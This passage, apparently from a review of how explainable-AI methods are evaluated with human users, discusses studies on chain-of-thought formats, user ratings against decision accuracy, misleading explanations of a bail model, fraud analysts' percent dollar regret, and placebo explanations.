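The two ratios use only some of the data, so even a study that looks large can estimate them imprecisely. In the example, a simple comparison of proportions gives p-values of about 0.09 for the increase in switching and 0.17 for the decrease in holding firm. A study would need about 80 relevant cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%.

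The researcher can choose cases that the model got wrong but can't choose which of them a participant will initially get right. Suppose participants' initial answers are right half of the time, the model is wrong a fifth of the time, and participants' errors are unrelated to the model's. Then only one answer in ten counts towards relative self-reliance, so collecting 80 of them takes about 800 answers per group. The real number is higher, because answers from the same person are similar and so provide less information than answers from different people. The analysis should account for this, for instance by calculating each ratio for each participant or by using a statistical model that includes differences between people.

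Including more of the model's errors reduces the number of answers needed, but participants may notice that the model is often wrong and become more suspicious than real users would be. The best error rate depends on the claim. A study of whether people can catch errors needs many errors, while a study of how much people benefit from a tool should keep the error rate close to the tool's actual rate.

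Researchers should also decide in advance which measure they will use to judge the claim, and report the results for all the others too. A study with ten measures has a good chance of finding at least one significant difference by luck.

### A 2026 study of chain-of-thought reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a different format would help people check this reasoning. The format divides it into separate steps, each containing the information needed to check it. Users can click a step to see which earlier ones it depends on, and can correct a single step, after which the model rewrites the rest. Schröppel calls the study human-grounded, following Doshi-Velez and Kim.

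Schröppel recruited 122 people through the online platform Prolific. After an example, each participant checked four solutions that the language model Llama 3.3 70B had written for math word problems. Two were correct and two incorrect, shown in random order. If a participant judged a solution wrong, they explained the mistake and the model tried again. One group saw the solutions in the new format and the other saw them as ordinary chain-of-thought text. The best-performing quarter of participants received a bonus.

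Schröppel analyzed data from 80 people after excluding 25 who failed attention checks and 36 who repeatedly copied text, which might mean that they were using outside tools. Both rules are reasonable, but together they excluded 42 people, about a third of the sample, so 19 people must have broken both. Exclusions after random assignment can make groups less comparable. For example, if one format made copying more tempting, that group would lose more of its less diligent members. Researchers should therefore report the number of people excluded from each group.

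Participants rated trust, usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 7. Schröppel also measured judgement accuracy (the share of first solutions that participants correctly classified as right or wrong) and correction likelihood (the share of wrong solutions that participants corrected through their feedback).

| Measure | New format (37 people) | Ordinary format (43 people) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
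| Ease of use, 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Usefulness, 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 | Yes |
| Trust, 1 to 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 | No |
| Judgement accuracy | 62% | 68% | No |
| Correction likelihood | 36% (13 people) | 60% (24 people) | No |

People rated the new format as easier to use and more useful, but they performed no better with it. The evidence for the ratings is also weaker than it appears in the table, because Schröppel used one-sided tests for them, which count only improvements, and two-sided tests for the behavioural measures. With a two-sided test, the difference in ease of use would still be significant, but the p-value for usefulness would be roughly 0.09.

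The difference in judgement accuracy was not significant, but that does not prove the formats are equally good. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from about 17 percentage points worse to 5 points better, so a small improvement is possible but a large one is unlikely.

The last row includes only people who correctly recognised at least one wrong solution, which was 13 of 37 with the new format and 24 of 43 with the ordinary one. The new-format group therefore caught at most 26 of its 74 wrong solutions, or 35%. The difference between the groups may be due to chance (a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.06), but a smaller share of people found errors with the format intended to help them do so. Correction likelihood is hard to compare because it covers only people who had already found a mistake.

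Schröppel suggests that the new format's length may have cancelled out its benefits. In a separate test without people, the model's solutions averaged 1,089 tokens (words or parts of words) in the new format and 345 in the ordinary one. The study can't confirm this explanation, because the groups' formats also differed in layout, links and how participants gave feedback. A third group with the new layout but shorter steps would help separate these effects. No group saw only the final answers, so the study can't show whether seeing any reasoning helps.

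Balancing right and wrong solutions made it possible to measure error detection with only four problems per person. But Llama solved about 95% of the problems in the full test set, so a participant who accepted every solution would score 50% in the study and about 95% on an ordinary selection of problems. The study's accuracy figures therefore do not show how well people would do with the system in normal use.

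## When simplified tasks and user ratings fail to predict decisions

Schröppel's questionnaire results favored the new reasoning format, although people were no better at judging the solutions with it. Buçinca and colleagues ran their two food experiments to test two shortcuts that evaluators often take, which are replacing the real decision with a simplified task and collecting ratings instead of measuring performance.

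### The two food experiments

Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of plates, and the simulated AI was wrong about their fat content in a quarter of the cases. Participants who received explanations saw examples in one half of the session and ingredient lists in the other. The examples were photographs of similar plates, and the lists named the main foods that the AI had recognised on the plate. Buçinca and colleagues treat the lists as rule-based explanations, because readers apply general knowledge, such as how fatty bacon is, to the plate in front of them.

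In the prediction experiment, the 183 participants included in the analysis saw the plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, participants judged the plate themselves without seeing its true fat content. Of the 102 included in the analysis, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with both types of explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

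| Result | Prediction: examples | Prediction: ingredient lists | Decision: examples | Decision: ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers overall | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

The two approximate figures follow from the published accuracy on the AI's right and wrong recommendations. The differences in trust and preference were significant in both experiments, but in opposite directions. A designer who relied on ratings from the prediction experiment would have chosen examples, while one who relied on ratings from the decision experiment would have chosen ingredient lists, which left people worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

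### Two claims with different support

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that simplified tasks may not predict results on real ones, and that ratings may not predict performance. The evidence for the first claim is mostly that participants preferred one type of explanation in the prediction experiment and the other in the decision experiment. The two types tied on accuracy in the prediction experiment, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in the decision experiment. Forward simulation therefore matched the decision results on overall accuracy, but it did not reveal the 15-point gap on cases where the AI was wrong. That gap matters a great deal if explanations are meant to help people catch errors.

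The second claim compares ratings and performance within the decision experiment. Each of the 65 participants saw six wrong recommendations, three with each type of explanation, which gave 195 answers per type. About 123 answers were right with examples and 94 with ingredient lists, yet people trusted the lists more. Ratings were therefore a poor guide to which type of explanation to use, but they were a fair guide to whether explanations helped at all. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendation (3.56 against 3.17), found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26) and were more accurate (74% against 68%).

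The experiments were limited to a simulated AI, online workers with no stake in the answers, and judgments about fat on plates of food. The tasks also differed in more than one respect, since only the prediction experiment showed the true fat content. That experiment's preference question was hypothetical, as participants said which AI they would rather use if they had to assess food. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a repeat with the same materials can't show that the finding extends to doctors or to real models.

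### Why a simplified task might mislead

Someone who has to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, while someone judging the food can ignore it and either accept the recommendation or trust their own eyes. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people avoid mental effort unless motivated or forced to make it, so a simplified task measures how people use explanations when they have to pay attention to them, which the real task doesn't require.

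This would explain the reversal. In the prediction experiment, 61% of participants said the ingredient lists required more thinking, and most preferred the examples. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that in the decision experiment, people found the lists too demanding to examine and followed the AI instead. They may also have thought the AI was more competent because its explanations looked difficult.

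A third study fits this account. Eleven people made the food decisions in person while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, which resembles the opinions in the prediction experiment. Having to talk about the explanations may have forced people to pay attention to them. If only 37% of people preferred examples, as in the decision experiment, eight or more people in a group of 11 would prefer them about 2% of the time. But the participants were mostly graduate students in their twenties, who may have differed from the online workers in other ways. The decision experiment also didn't measure mental effort or time spent on the explanations, so the account remains an inference.

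A better test is to force people to pay attention. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared two ordinary ways of showing explanations with three designs that made people think before accepting the AI's advice. It predicted that these three designs would reduce over-reliance and that people would like them less. Both predictions held, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), and people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Ratings could therefore consistently favour designs that lead to worse decisions, because the effort that improves decisions is also unpleasant.

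### Easier to predict, no better to use

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had the same people predict a model's output and then make a decision with its help. In four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total, lay people estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, aided by estimates from a linear regression model, which computes a weighted sum of the features. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same model estimates, but the researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether participants could see its weights.

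Simulation error is |m − uₘ|, where m is the model's estimate of an apartment's price and uₘ is the participant's guess at that estimate. Deviation is |m − uₐ|, where uₐ is the participant's own estimate of the price. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model had the lowest simulation error, which is usually taken to mean that they understood the model best. Yet their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

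The model added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than participants who couldn't, even though the weights showed its cause. The result held in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high.

The difference between visible and hidden weights disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before seeing the model. It also disappeared in the fourth, where participants read a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that a screen full of numbers distracted people from the flat itself. If so, people here may have focused so much on the explanation that they neglected the flat, whereas people in the food experiments may have given the explanation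 too little attention.

Forward simulation did identify the weakest design. The eight-feature model with visible weights had the worst simulation error in the first two experiments, and it also did worst on deviation and on the accuracy of people's price estimates. But simulation results did not reliably show which of the other designs would lead to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this pattern in an analysis they had not planned in advance, so it needs a separate test.

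Their participants' stated confidence also did not predict how closely they followed a model. In the first experiment, people were more confident in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model with hidden weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed both to the same degree. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

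### Ratings set against simulation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared people's ratings of explanations with their ability to predict a model's output. They tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 responses. All the students had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. The explanations came from LIME, the rule-based method Anchors, a method based on similar known cases (Prototype), a method that shows which edits would flip the output, and a combination of all four.

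In one version of counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited copy of the input, and predicted the output for the copy. They did this first without explanations and then with them, and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". If ratings were a good proxy for how well explanations help people predict, participants should have predicted better on the cases whose explanations they rated highly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on incomes (95% confidence intervals). Both intervals include zero.

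These intervals include zero, but Hase and Bansal point out that their results do not rule out an association. At the top of the interval, an explanation rated 7 would be associated with accuracy about 15 points higher than one rated 4, a larger difference than any improvement they measured for a method. The data are therefore consistent with ratings that are either worthless or quite informative.

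The methods' ratings only partly matched their effects on accuracy. LIME had the highest average rating for both types of data. It raised accuracy by about 11 points on incomes, the only significant gain when the results are split by type of data, and by about one point on reviews. The combined explanation had the second-highest rating on incomes but raised accuracy there by only 0.3 points. Prototype explanations had the lowest rating on incomes, yet they were the only ones to improve counterfactual simulation significantly when the two types of data were pooled. Simulation is itself a simplified task, so even a strong correlation between ratings and simulation accuracy would not have shown that ratings predict decisions.

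People may also fail to pick what helps them personally. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), users chose which of several plans would help them answer a question, but then followed a randomly assigned plan. Their accuracy and speed did not depend on whether they got the plan they had chosen. The plans were for solving problems, not explaining a model, so the result applies to interpretability only by analogy. Still, it weakens the idea that ratings look uninformative only because researchers average over people with different tastes.

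User ratings can mislead partly because people rate the answer along with the explanation. *When more precision is worse* (2026) notes that people's ratings of an AI's performance depend strongly on whether they agree with its decision. Hase and Bansal told participants to ignore whether the model was right. Average ratings were still somewhat higher when the model was right (4.44 against 4.12 on reviews, 5.09 against 4.64 on incomes), but the differences were not significant. The instruction probably helped, and it is easy to add.

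### Raising approval without improving anything

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to make people approve of a bad model. They surveyed law students about which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

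Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one of three sets of rules that imitated it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each set of rules agreed with the model in at least 97% of cases.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two desired features | 98.9% | 10% |
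| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the two desired features, without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Rules that omit race and gender can imitate a model that uses them, because other facts about a defendant are correlated with both. In the extreme case, where two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, an explanation that predicts 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0 perfectly matches a model that predicts 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, even though the explanation uses the wrong feature.

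The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are rough, but a gap between 9% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked the students whether they would deploy the model, but nobody made a bail decision, so the study can't show how many bad decisions would have followed. It does show that approval can change by almost 80 percentage points while the model stays the same. The students reacted sensibly to what they saw, but they had no way to know what the rules left out, and a satisfaction questionnaire would not have revealed it.

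*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) suggests that making explanations more convincing doesn't improve decisions either. In an exploratory analysis, 30% of the people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to vary in persuasiveness. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found a similar pattern. In its high-accuracy condition, participants who saw counterfactual explanations agreed with the AI most, including on its mistakes, and performed worst. Their confidence averaged 3.97, close to the most confident group's 4.07.

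### Evidence on the other side

The explanation that users rate highest is sometimes also the best one. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group saw only the answers, while the others also saw either ChatGPT-5's explanation, a human-written explanation based on a commercial preparation guide, or the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave each option.

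| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Wrong AI answers corrected | Understanding, 1 to 5 | Clarity, 1 to 5 | Trust, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 |
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 27.5% | – | – | – |

The explanations people rated highest also led to the highest accuracy. Participants who saw them followed the AI more often when it was right (89.2% of the time, against 62.5% with the answer alone) and corrected it more often when it was wrong. They were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. This result shows that ratings and performance do not always diverge.

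The study was small, however, with 20 people in each group, all with backgrounds in science or engineering. The differences in understanding and clarity were significant, but those in trust were not. With three rated formats, the best-rated one will also be the most accurate a third of the time by chance. The paper gives the same test statistic (22.30) for the differences in accuracy and in error correction, which looks like a copying error, though the separate pairwise comparisons support the gain in accuracy. Participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

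Cohen and colleagues found something different with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one study, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%. In another study, with 100 people, those shown probabilities rated them the clearest format and had the highest accuracy (60.5%), but none of the four ways of presenting the AI's advice was significantly better than any other.

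### When ratings and results agree

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written questions better than visual puzzles, where readers have to translate the words back into shapes. They caution that their studies also differed in the models, the quality of the explanations and the spread of the probabilities, so they can't isolate a cause. The suggestion is still worth pursuing. Someone reading an argument about an LSAT question can check each step against the text, so they have usually tested an explanation in some way before finding it clear. The law students in the bail study couldn't do this because they had nothing to check the rules against.

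The task must also leave room for explanations to improve people's decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments, on spotting deceptive text and on judging the sentiment of text, and found that the tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could add to what people managed without them. Where people already do nearly as well as they can, every explanation will produce about the same accuracy, so ratings can't predict differences in accuracy, even though people may like some explanations much more than others. A pilot without explanations, run before the main study, would show how much room there is for improvement.

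Simplified tasks and user ratings seem most likely to predict decisions when readers can verify the explanation for themselves, the explanations differ greatly in quality, and people have room to improve at the task. They seem least likely to do so when the explanation hides something or works by making people think harder than they would like. This is an interpretation of a handful of studies, not an established rule. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports more generally that, in comparative work, how explainable people find a system correlates strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy.

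### Using ratings and simplified tasks safely

To show that an explanation improves decisions, researchers still need to test decisions. They also need to score accuracy separately for cases where the model's advice was right and cases where it was wrong, because explanations using examples and those using ingredient lists led to different accuracy only when the model was wrong.

Ratings are worth collecting alongside those scores. They can show that people find a screen confusing, or that an effective tool is so tiresome that nobody will use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that people may be more willing to adopt simple models because they find them appealing. Since each of their models improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments, greater willingness to use one would itself be a benefit. But ratings can't establish which of two explanations is better or whether a model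 deserves trust. A placebo explanation is an easy safeguard here too, because if people rate it as highly as the others, their ratings are not evidence of faithfulness.

Accuracy at forward simulation may be enough to rule out a design that baffles people, but it should not be the only basis for choosing the best one. Preferences that people express during a simulation task are even weaker evidence, because they reversed when Buçinca and colleagues changed the task.

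Researchers who have to use a simplified task can make it more like the real one. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* recommends a task closely connected to the real world and participants who know something about the subject, but not so much that their knowledge determines the result. The attention account also implies that participants should be free to ignore the explanation, as real users are. Putting the explanation behind a button would also let researchers count how many people open it.

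Evaluators should keep measurements from interfering with one another. People who think aloud probably pay closer attention to explanations, so think-aloud sessions belong in a separate study from the one that measures performance. Asking people to predict the model's output just before they decide may also anchor their decision. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, seeing the two-feature model's weights on earlier apartments shifted people's supposedly independent estimates towards the model's, so the researchers had to collect all the first estimates before introducing the model.

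Finally, researchers who want to use ratings in place of performance in later studies can first validate them case by case, as they would an automatic score. This takes a lot of data. Hase and Bansal had more than 500 rated answers for each type of data, but their estimate of how much performance changed with each extra rating point still had a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

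## Designing an experiment with real users, tasks and data

An experiment on people's actual decisions has to separate the explanation's effect from that of everything else on the screen. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* that a convincing experiment needs a real problem with a well-defined goal and metrics, real data, and a user study with real users. The fraud study that three of them published with others in 2022 adds a fourth requirement, a sound way to infer the explanations' incremental effect, meaning the change in results when an explanation is added to a prediction that users already see.

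### The four requirements as design steps

Designing the task means writing down who decides, which options they have and the consequences of each mistake. In their policy paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss inspecting homes for lead hazards. If 5% of homes have a hazard, 300 random inspections would find about 15. If 30% of the homes a model flags have a hazard, inspecting 300 of them would find 90, but inspectors would also visit 210 safe homes. An explanation would help if it let inspectors recognise some of those 210 in advance and visit other homes instead, so the metric should be the number of hazards found per 300 visits. Accuracy across all homes would be a poor metric, because a model that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time.

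The policy paper also separates the decision to intervene from the choice of intervention. A model may correctly predict that a student won't graduate on time without showing whether the cause is bullying, a difficult course or transport problems. An explanation could help a school choose the right support even if it didn't improve the prediction, so the experiment has to specify which decision it tests.

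The data should consist of cases that users would actually see, in their usual proportions. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran an earlier experiment with the same merchant, using only cases from the band of uncertain scores that the analysts review. The transactions dated from after the model had gone into use, so it could not have seen them in training. Recorded cases are convenient because researchers can tell which ones turned out to be fraudulent, but analysts reviewing them know that no customer is waiting for an answer.

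Participants should be people who do the job, working with their usual software. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that studies with online workers reveal little about how an explanation will perform in practice, because the result depends on how the prediction, the explanation and the user's expertise interact.

To measure what each piece of information adds, an experiment needs conditions that differ in only one respect. In XAI Test, a procedure by Jesus and colleagues, analysts first see only a transaction's details, then the details with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The researchers also used the same format for all three explanation methods, a list of six features in plain language, with red for those that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it. If the layouts had differed, a method could have performed better because it was easier to read.

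### Percent dollar regret

Because the two kinds of mistake cost the merchant different amounts, Amarasinghe and colleagues used percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

regret = 1 − (realised revenue ÷ possible revenue)

Let W be the revenue from perfect decisions, F the total price of the frauds that analysts approved, and B the total price of the legitimate purchases they blocked. A missed fraud costs 3 times its price and a blocked sale 0.8 times, so realised revenue is W − 3F − 0.8B, which gives

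regret = (3F + 0.8B) ÷ W

Suppose two analysts each review the same 100 transactions of 100 dollars each, 15 of them fraudulent. The first misses 8 frauds and blocks 10 good sales, so F is 800 dollars, B is 1,000 dollars, and the mistakes cost 2,400 + 800 = 3,200 dollars. The second misses 10 frauds and blocks 5 good sales, which costs 3,000 + 400 = 3,400 dollars.

The percentages depend on what counts as possible revenue. If a good customer is worth four times the price of the current purchase because they will come back, the 85 good sales are worth 34,000 dollars. That multiple also fits the cost of a blocked sale, since losing one in five such customers would cost 0.8 times the price on average.

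| Policy | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 82% | 3,200 dollars | 9.4% |
| Second analyst | 85% | 3,400 dollars | 10.0% |
| Approve everything | 85% | 4,500 dollars | 13.2% |
| Decline everything | 15% | 6,800 dollars | 20.0% |

The second analyst is more accurate but loses the merchant more money, and approving everything would be just as accurate. If only the current sale counted, possible revenue would be 8,500 dollars and the two analysts' regrets would be 37.6% and 40.0%. The analysts would still rank in the same order, because W is the same for everyone who reviews the same cases.

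The costs can change which analyst does better, though. If a missed fraud cost only twice its price, both analysts would lose 2,400 dollars, and at any lower cost the second would be better. Researchers should agree on the costs with the organisation before the experiment and check afterwards whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to them.

The sign of the fraud term is easy to get wrong. The published formula adds this term and sets its multiplier, α, to −3, so a missed fraud reduces revenue. A programmer who read α as a cost of 3 and kept the plus sign would calculate the first analyst's revenue as 34,000 + 2,400 − 800 = 35,600 dollars, more than perfect decisions could earn. Regret would be −4.7% for the first analyst and −7.6% for the second, so the analyst who missed more frauds would score better. Running the code on a reviewer who approves everything is a simple way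 to catch this error, since that reviewer should never earn more than a perfect one.

### Two experiments with the same analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several features of the earlier design to make it more like the analysts' job.

| Design choice | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud in the sample | 50% | 15% |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
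| Conditions | 5 | 7, including two with placebo explanations |
| Transactions per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Main measures of performance | Accuracy and time | Percent dollar regret and time |

Jesus and colleagues found that analysts were most accurate with the transaction's details alone.

| Shown to analysts | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
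| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

The score made analysts faster but less accurate, leaving them barely better than chance. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. Analysts rated TreeInterpreter most favourably, although they were least accurate when using it. None of the differences in accuracy between the three explanation methods was significant.

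In the later experiment, adding the score to the transaction's details reduced analysts' average time from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds. Explanations slowed them down again and made them more confident, but did not improve their decisions. Placebo explanations did about as well as real ones.

Some or all of the 28-second gain may come from fewer escalations rather than faster reading, because the averages include the 600-second penalty for escalation. In a condition with 500 transactions, each escalation raised the average by 1.2 seconds, so about 23 fewer escalations would produce the whole gain even if analysts read at the same speed. Researchers who include such a penalty should also report the number of escalations and the time without the penalty.

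### Why the two studies disagreed

The share of fraud in the sample matters because analysts bring habits from their normal work, where fraud is much rarer. In the earlier study, they classed about 77% of transactions as legitimate when only half were. This tendency would be reasonable on the job, but it makes them miss many frauds in a balanced sample.

A rough calculation shows how much the mix alone can change the ranking. Jesus and colleagues reported recall (the share of frauds that analysts caught) and the false positive rate (the share of good transactions they blocked). Suppose that these rates would stay the same if only 15% of transactions were fraudulent, and that all transactions had the same price. The regret figures below use the costs and customer value from the worked example.

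| Shown to analysts | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Regret at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 35.9% | 15.7% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Details and score | 25.0% | 19.6% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With LIME | 27.0% | 10.1% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 25.6% | 12.7% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| With TreeSHAP | 31.1% | 12.0% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

The details-only condition falls from first to fourth on accuracy, although the analysts' rates have not changed. It does better on regret, almost matching LIME and TreeSHAP, because analysts caught more frauds without the model's help. These figures illustrate the problem, but a second experiment might have given different results because analysts might behave differently with a different mix.

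The score-only condition comes last however the results are weighted, so the mix can't explain why it did so badly in the first study and well in the second. With only 200 transactions, its accuracy had a 90% margin of error of about six percentage points, so some of its poor result may be bad luck. If so, any explanation added to the score would have looked helpful. Analysts also had to approve or decline every case, including those they would normally have passed to a colleague.

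The two papers also differ on the first experiment's result. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe its explanations as significantly improving accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. A simple test comparing the three explanation conditions, pooled, with the score-only condition gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is significant at the 10% level that Jesus and colleagues used. The description may therefore depend on how the data are grouped. Jesus and colleagues had planned the explanation conditions to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, but the largest gain over the score alone was under 9.

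Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the mix, the options, the metric and the sample size together, so their experiment can't show which change mattered most. Testing each change separately would have taken the same three people many more hours.

### The missing control in the anaesthesia study

A study can use real data and real experts and still be unable to show what an explanation adds. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) introduced Prescience, a system that predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low. It also shows which factors raise or lower the risk, such as a high body mass index or a low volume of air per breath.

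The researchers replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthesiologists, who estimated the risk with and without Prescience. To avoid showing any doctor the same case twice, they split the cases into two similar sets and let each doctor use Prescience on only one set. They scored the estimates using AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with prediction and explanation | Prescience alone |
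|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, for the whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During the operation, for the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Doctors clearly did better with Prescience, but no group saw the prediction without the explanation, so the gain of 0.16 at the start of the operation combines the effects of both. A doctor who copied the prediction and ignored the explanation would have scored 0.83, so the prediction alone could account for the entire gain. The explanation might have reduced it. Lundberg and colleagues found that doctors who moved away from the system's estimate were more likely to be wrong than right, and the list of contributing factors may have given them reasons to move. The list may also have led some doctors to trust a good prediction that they would otherwise have ignored. A group that saw only the prediction would have helped distinguish these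 possibilities.

The task may also have hidden the explanation's main benefit, because doctors only estimated risk. In an operating theatre, they would also have to decide what to change. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that about 20% of the risk prediction depends on drugs and settings under the anaesthesiologist's control. Knowing that the risk comes from one of these drugs or settings could help a doctor prevent the problem, even if it did not improve the estimate. To detect this benefit, an experiment would have to record what the doctors chose to do.

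The sample also had far more episodes of low oxygen than normal. About half the operations included at least one, and about a third of the time points in the second task came just before one. The mix doesn't directly change AUC, which measures how well doctors rank cases, but doctors who expect frequent trouble may pay closer attention. Lundberg and colleagues nevertheless extrapolated to the 30 million operations performed in the United States each year. They assumed that doctors currently anticipate 15% of episodes and estimated that with Prescience they might anticipate 30%, or about 2.4 million more episodes a year. They said that trials during live operations were needed to confirm the improvement.

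### What a placebo condition adds

If people perform better with real explanations than with placebos, they probably used the content. If they perform equally well with both, and better than with the prediction alone, seeing any explanation may have been enough, perhaps because it made them slow down.

A placebo should look like a real explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) shuffled written explanations between cases, so that each one described a different case from the one on the screen, while style and length stayed the same on average. Participants had to judge the size of an error, and everyone saw the features, their SHAP values and the metrics.

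| Written explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Real explanations made people significantly more confident than no explanation did (p = 0.002), and the increase for placebos just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Without the placebo condition, a researcher might have assumed that people were more confident because they had learned something from the explanation. The results do not rule out an effect on accuracy, because the odds of a correct answer with a real explanation were estimated at between 0.68 and 2.28 times the odds without one.

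*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that researchers rarely use placebo explanations. It describes earlier experiments in which placebos strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, or increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In an earlier chess-puzzle experiment by the same team, people did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebos.

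An experiment with placebo explanations still needs a prediction-only condition. Experts may notice that a placebo is irrelevant and begin to doubt the model's score, and a real explanation would then beat the placebo only because the placebo did harm. The two placebo conditions in the fraud study were useful because Amarasinghe and colleagues could compare both with the score alone. Experiments with placebos should use recorded cases, since a misleading explanation in a live system could affect a real customer or patient.

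### How much the fraud study can prove

The fraud study found no significant benefit, but Amarasinghe and colleagues reported its statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) only for decision time, not for regret. Martin and colleagues repeated the study with simulated users and published 90% confidence intervals, which give an estimate of the uncertainty in regret. Their figure for the score alone differs slightly from the original 8.9%. The last column below is a rough calculation that treats the conditions as independent.

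| Condition | Analysts' regret | 90% interval | Difference from score alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 9.2% | 6.8% to 11.2% | – |
| TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 7.8% to 11.6% | +0.5 (−2.4 to +3.4) |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 8.1% to 11.9% | +0.8 (−2.1 to +3.7) |
| LIME | 11.6% | 8.7% to 14.5% | +2.4 (−1.2 to +6.0) |

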